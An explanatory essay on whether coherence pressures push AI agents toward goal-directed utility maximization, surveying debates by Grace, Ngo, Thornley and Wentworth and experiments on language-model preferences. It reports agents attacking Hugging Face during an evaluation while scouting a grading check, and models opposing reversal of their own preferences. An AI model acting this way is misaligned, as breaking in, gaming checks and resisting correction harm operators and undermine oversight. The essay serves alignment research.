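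Ngo illustrates this with "health points". Many video game characters have health points and die when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, for example that having more is always good, but it would be odd to conclude that real people should try to have more of them. Somebody might insist that people must have something like health points, since they die if they take too much damage. If a critic objected that defining health points by when people die makes the concept empty, the defender could answer that health points also depend on internal features, "like the tendency to die in a range of circumstances". Ngo means this as a parody of Grace's footnote. Health points are related to health, and expected utility to goals, but he thinks nobody yet understands the relationship well. Until they do, he says, talking about expected utility instead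 of goals mainly hides the confusion and makes the arguments seem stronger than they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, loved the analogy but drew the opposite lesson from it. Suppose somebody proved that using health points is the best way for a doctor to decide which patients to treat first, or for a group to decide who should take a dangerous job. Each person has some number of points and very probably dies on reaching zero. Similar injuries take similar numbers of points from everyone, so a bullet in the thigh takes five from anyone. Kokotajlo thinks this proof would be a huge advance in understanding health and risk, even though it would rely on an ordinary, undefined notion of "damage".

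Ngo agreed that such a system would be great if it helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. He would worry if doctors also used it to treat patients or design prostheses. An engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues, metabolic pathways or the liver's role in digestion. He thinks people who use utilities to reason about the design of advanced AI are making this mistake, and that understanding goals will require studying concepts, instincts and desires and the roles they play in thinking.

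Adam Shimi, who was studying goal-directedness at the time, looked for a middle position. He thought the mistake was to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that encodes only one exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. He expected that if researchers could use facts about cognition to rule out such functions, maximizing one of the remaining functions would capture most of what matters about having goals. Ngo replied that researchers in the era of symbolic AI had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms and had failed badly, though he did not consider this decisive. Shimi hoped the mapping would be easier when the aim was to understand behavior rather than to build more capable systems.

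Kokotajlo is right that a concept can be useful before it is fully defined. But his doctor uses health points to compare patients from the outside, whereas Grace mostly describes an agent that detects and repairs conflicts among its own preferences. Her claim is about how the agent works inside, so Ngo's liver example applies to it. Ngo's objection is less damaging to the other two routes she mentions, through an agent's makers and through its competitors. A company that loses a dollar each time its software trades in a circle can measure the loss without knowing whether the software has preferences.

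### The 2026 exchange on reinforcement learning

In 2026 a commenter under Shah's essay made an argument that relies on the makers' route. The commenter first described a money pump like the one in the pizza example, in which an agent with circular tastes in fruit loses three cents on each trip around the circle, and said that this is only the theory. In practice, the commenter argued, developers train AI by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Almost any such process that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles. Evolution also selects against such strategies in organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked desires.

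Shah's defender can reply that the agent might have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades. The commenter answered that reinforcement learning "would crush out" such preferences. If an agent's score is the money it has at the end, then going around the circle ten times costs it thirty cents, and training will favor agents that go around less often. The commenter gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the result. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and METR, an independent evaluator, found that they were scouting out a grading check that OpenAI never ran. The commenter thought that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack.

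The person who replied accepted nearly all of this but denied that it refuted Shah. In the reply, the case for danger has two premises. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that if outcomes matter to a competent enough agent, it will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the argument needs the first premise. An agent might, for example, want to avoid all planning and act at random, and it could satisfy that desire with perfect competence without threatening anybody. The commenter had given a good reason to believe the first premise, but the argument still depends on it. The reason was that people train AI systems in ways that make outcomes matter to the systems, especially when the training rewards answers a program can check.

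The reply is right about the logic. The commenter's case depends on the assumption that training "grades later outcomes". A training process that awarded a point for every trade would produce an agent that goes around the circle as fast as it can. The Hugging Face agents had trained and worked under systems that scored their results, so their persistence is some evidence of what such training produces, but not of how machines built in another way would behave.

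In practice the two sides hold similar views. The person who replied has a "very strong default expectation" that future powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but added that no airtight theorem shows this, and that the possibility this leaves open is important for making AI safe. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, names three main arguments for expecting AI that ruthlessly pursues outcomes, which he calls the external competition, internal competition and training arguments. He thinks each points in the right direction. Shah has also moved toward this view. He wrote that when he published his essay, he did not think scaling up deep reinforcement learning alone would lead to human-level AI. He later thought this more likely, which made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still thought it unclear whether this kind of training produces them.

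Training can exert this pressure on a machine that has no goals, just as selection can on agents that have only reflexes. But someone outside the machine has to choose outcomes and score them.

### Reception

LessWrong's team curated Grace's post, selecting it for a wider readership. Ben Pace, who announced the selection, called the post "a valuable step in this conversation". Gordon Seidoh Worley praised its attention to what happens inside an agent. He argued that two AIs can fit the same utility function and still behave differently in a new situation, so people who model only their outward behavior will keep being surprised.

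Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the post in 2023 and called it the best thing to link to for explaining the point of coherence arguments in AI alignment. He considered those arguments crucial but saw many people either stretch them too far or dismiss them completely. Ngo's objection is the highest-scoring comment under the post.

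## Does the pressure lead to coherence, and how strong is it?

When Grace argued that conflicting preferences create pressure to change, she assumed that an agent would want to make them consistent. In a second post in 2021, she asked whether the agent has any more reason to make them consistent than to make them less so. Losing money for nothing is plainly bad for an agent that already has a consistent ranking. But the man in the pizza example lost his penny through a series of swaps, each of which he saw as an improvement. Grace asked why he should change his preferences because of the penny and ignore the improvements.

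### The apple worth both $1 and $2

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can gain a dollar by buying an apple for $1 and selling it for $2, or lose a dollar by buying at $2 and selling at $1. It considers each of these trades neutral, so it is implicitly indifferent to gaining or losing a dollar.

The agent can reach every other combination of apples and money in the same way. To change its holdings by *x* apples and *y* dollars, it buys 2*x* + *y* apples at $1 and sells *x* + *y* apples at $2, where a negative purchase is a sale and vice versa. For example, it can go from four apples to two without changing its money by selling four at $1 and buying two back at $2. The inconsistency also spreads to other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic,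 where anything follows from a contradiction. She was not sure that the inconsistency always spreads so far, and a reader suggested that an agent could contain it by refusing to trade the affected goods for others, as people do with things they hold sacred.

An agent that implicitly values everything equally can see becoming more coherent as an improvement, but it can see becoming less coherent as one too. Grace noted that people don't seem to be like this. Slightly incoherent people don't think they are indifferent between everything, and she had the impression that people become more coherent over time. She wanted an explanation that would also cover alien AI minds.

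An agent that noticed all these implied indifferences and accepted them would become coherent, but it would no longer pursue anything. This is a further problem for her first post, because her hypothesis that reform leaves an agent much as it was can hold only if agents don't reform in this way.

The most detailed reply to Grace begins with the limits of attention. People cannot hold a whole situation in mind, so different comparisons bring out different preferences. Offered five lovely plates or the same five plus ten ugly ones, a person may take the larger set because it contains more. Offered that larger set or five middling plates, the same person may choose the middling ones because their average quality is higher, and may then prefer the five lovely plates to those. If each switch costs 25 cents, going around once costs 75 cents. But the person will probably soon notice that they have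 the same plates as three trades ago and less money. People gradually learn to notice when their preferences conflict, because fixing the conflict serves both preferences. The reply's analogy is to traders, who make a market's prices more consistent by looking for arbitrage.

This reply answers Grace's puzzle by giving a direct comparison more weight than a chain of swaps. The agent with the apples concludes that $3 and $2 are equally good only by adding up trades, never by comparing the two directly. A person will usually go with the direct comparison. The reply applies to a machine only if the machine cares about future states and not about the trading itself, remembers where it was three trades ago, and learns from the comparison. The reply supports only the first of these assumptions, on the grounds that people care about future states and will build AI to bring about the ones they want.

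An agent can try to make its preferences coherent and fail. In her 2022 list of gaps in the case for AI risk, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that its preferences sometimes rank oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace guessed that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but she did not know.

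### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

Even if reform usually works, it may not lead to expected utility maximization. Maximizing expected utility requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them equally. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid being exploited.

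Failing to rank two things is different from counting them equal. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. This person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but ranks neither against the album. No set of scores can treat both missing rankings as ties, because the egg would then have the same score with and without the dollar, which contradicts that preference.

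Such a person could be exploited, since they might trade A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up a dollar worse off. But unlike the man with circular tastes in pizza, they have no preference that pushes them into either trade. Thornley's solution is a policy of never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up A, they refuse A-minus and keep B. This never requires them to act against their preferences, because they don't prefer A-minus to B.

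Thornley argued that this policy defeats every money pump for incomplete preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. He also pointed out that Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had offered as the proof behind his examples, assumes complete and transitive preferences. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent must have them.

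John Wentworth and a co-author replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences still has an incentive to complete them. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. So John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni.

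John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose that without it they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. If John's concession moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy, and David's moves ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they now get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 40%. Both prefer this, because pepperoni has replaced some of the mushroom and anchovy is as likely as before. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are stable, because a system with any other preferences could gain from another such contract.

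The authors list several weaknesses in their own argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd, and they must agree on which offers are likely. The authors suggest that planning only at the start makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance and the agent then acts on them without looking ahead.

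Thornley answered that the contract helps only because John and David follow a shortsighted rule. They could compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good for both and better for one. If they can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they will trade away mushroom without a contract. Otherwise, they won't know what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain later offer as part of a gamble and ask whether it prefers the gamble to what it has.

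Thornley seems right about an agent reforming itself, but he accepts that designers or training might complete an agent's preferences from outside. He wants designers to keep the preferences incomplete, because he thinks this could make AI systems easier to shut down. He also concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would start choosing the egg, and by its present standards that would be no worse. The gaps could therefore disappear even without pressure to close them.

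This weakens the claim that reform ends in expected utility maximization more than it weakens Grace's claim that reform makes agents more goal-directed. An agent that follows Thornley's policy stops wasting resources and can effectively pursue what it wants, even though no single set of scores describes its preferences.

An agent might also find an easier way to stop its losses than making its values consistent. Under Grace's first post, romeostevensit commented that a creature facing one particular money pump could install "a cheap hack" to avoid it, which would relieve the pressure. Grace's gym assistant, for example, could adopt a rule against accepting a discount right after an upgrade. Its user would pay $7 a week and keep the morning classes, instead of paying $6 for less than the $5 membership offered, but the assistant would still have no consistent value for the classes. Making its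 values consistent becomes easier than adding such rules one at a time only when the agent faces enough different traps, which may never happen in a narrow job.

### Measurements in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences, using a set of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

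P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much that score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The better the fitted scores predict the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models did better on nearly every test. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled preference triples were circular, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also scored gambles closer to the average score of the possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time.

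The researchers could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, and in larger models these predictions were nearly as good as the scores fitted to the choices. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody can say what a machine's internal preferences are. But finding such information inside a model does not show that the model uses it to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues use "coherent" in a sense close to Grace's, for complete and transitive preferences. But they compared different models and did not track changes within any one model. Larger models may have more consistent preferences because training removed conflicts, as Grace's argument would suggest, or because they understand the questions better. The researchers also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to reversing strong preferences.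 This result is about opposition to changing preferences, so it doesn't show whether a model would resolve a conflict between them.

A later paper, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), found more conflict. It gave seven open-weight models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and atomic isotopes, with 50 items in each set. If a model has one ranking and its lapses are random, then when it picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* at least half the time, it should pick *i* over *k* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than random noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,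 but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. The rule assumes that the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes vary more than others. Their formula can therefore break the rule, but it cannot produce a circle like the one in the car dilemma. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than any single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for the human answers. Gemma needed about three rankings for the jokes. The researchers say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but if they are right, an incoherent model resembles Grace's parked car with several passengers who each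 want to choose the destination.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a mistake much like the gym assistant's. An AI assistant may have to estimate how much its user would pay for various items. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment that would make the user indifferent to swapping one item for the other. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' estimates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still respond to features that should make no difference.

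Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. Working partly through a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, they gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error from consistently getting the same thing wrong, and variance is the error from giving different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error (bias² plus variance). If bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.01, error-incoherence is 10%. If a better model reduces these to 0.001 and 0.004, total error falls from 0.1 to 0.005, but error-incoherence rises to 80%.

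Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

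*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. It also objects to the measure, because a model that almost never errs can score as very incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that the terminology had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers defended their finding about longer tasks, and the critic agreed that they could have honestly reported it.

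The critic is right that we cannot tell from this measure whether a model's preferences conflict, because a model with perfectly consistent preferences may still make scattered errors on a hard problem. But the finding about longer tasks is relevant to what Grace calls strongly having goals, which requires pursuing outcomes effectively as well as wanting them consistently. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance tends to accumulate over a series of actions unless corrected. They could reduce it by averaging many answers to one question, but an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

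None of these experiments tested whether a model that finds a conflict in its own preferences will repair it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this in people by pointing out their inconsistent choices and letting them reconsider. Researchers could do the same with a language model, but they would also need to check whether the repair lasts. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it. A model that corrected itself in one conversation would therefore start the next with the old conflict, unless it kept notes or its makers retrained it.

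### How Grace weighs the pressure

In her 2022 list, Grace describes the forces toward goal-directedness as "presumably of finite strength". She says that whether coherence pressure is dangerous depends on how quickly it changes a given system and how goal-directed a system must be to cause a disaster. Nobody knows either of these, so the pressure's existence does not show that it will cause a disaster within any particular time.

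She also distinguishes utility maximizers from "pseudo-agents", which push toward some outcome without maximizing anything. Perfect maximization takes too much computation, so every real agent is at best a pseudo-agent. A thermostat is a simple one. A more advanced version might also control the windows, and one much closer to a maximizer might build a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees. Grace suspects that pseudo-agents don't fall on a single scale, because a system's tendency to make itself more coherent may be quite separate from how consistently it judges its options. Mazeika and colleagues measured consistency, so we may learn little from their results about whether systems tend to make themselves more coherent.

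Grace does not think that economic incentives clearly favor the most goal-directed systems. Companies want AI that can work out for itself how to achieve an objective. But if a strong maximizer does great harm when its goal is slightly wrong, they also have reason not to build one. She notes that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the most profitable systems to be fairly goal-directed, and probably more so than is good for society, because their makers won't bear all of the resulting harm.

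To show what weak pressure might look like, Grace imagines a future in which people never see incoherent AI systems making themselves more coherent. One system tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible by planning and forecasting as a capable manager would, but it does not invent technology to control everyone's brain, because its makers did not design it to do that. She offers this only as a possibility. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to a collection of reflexes than to a maximizer, but added that "present systems aren't the concern".
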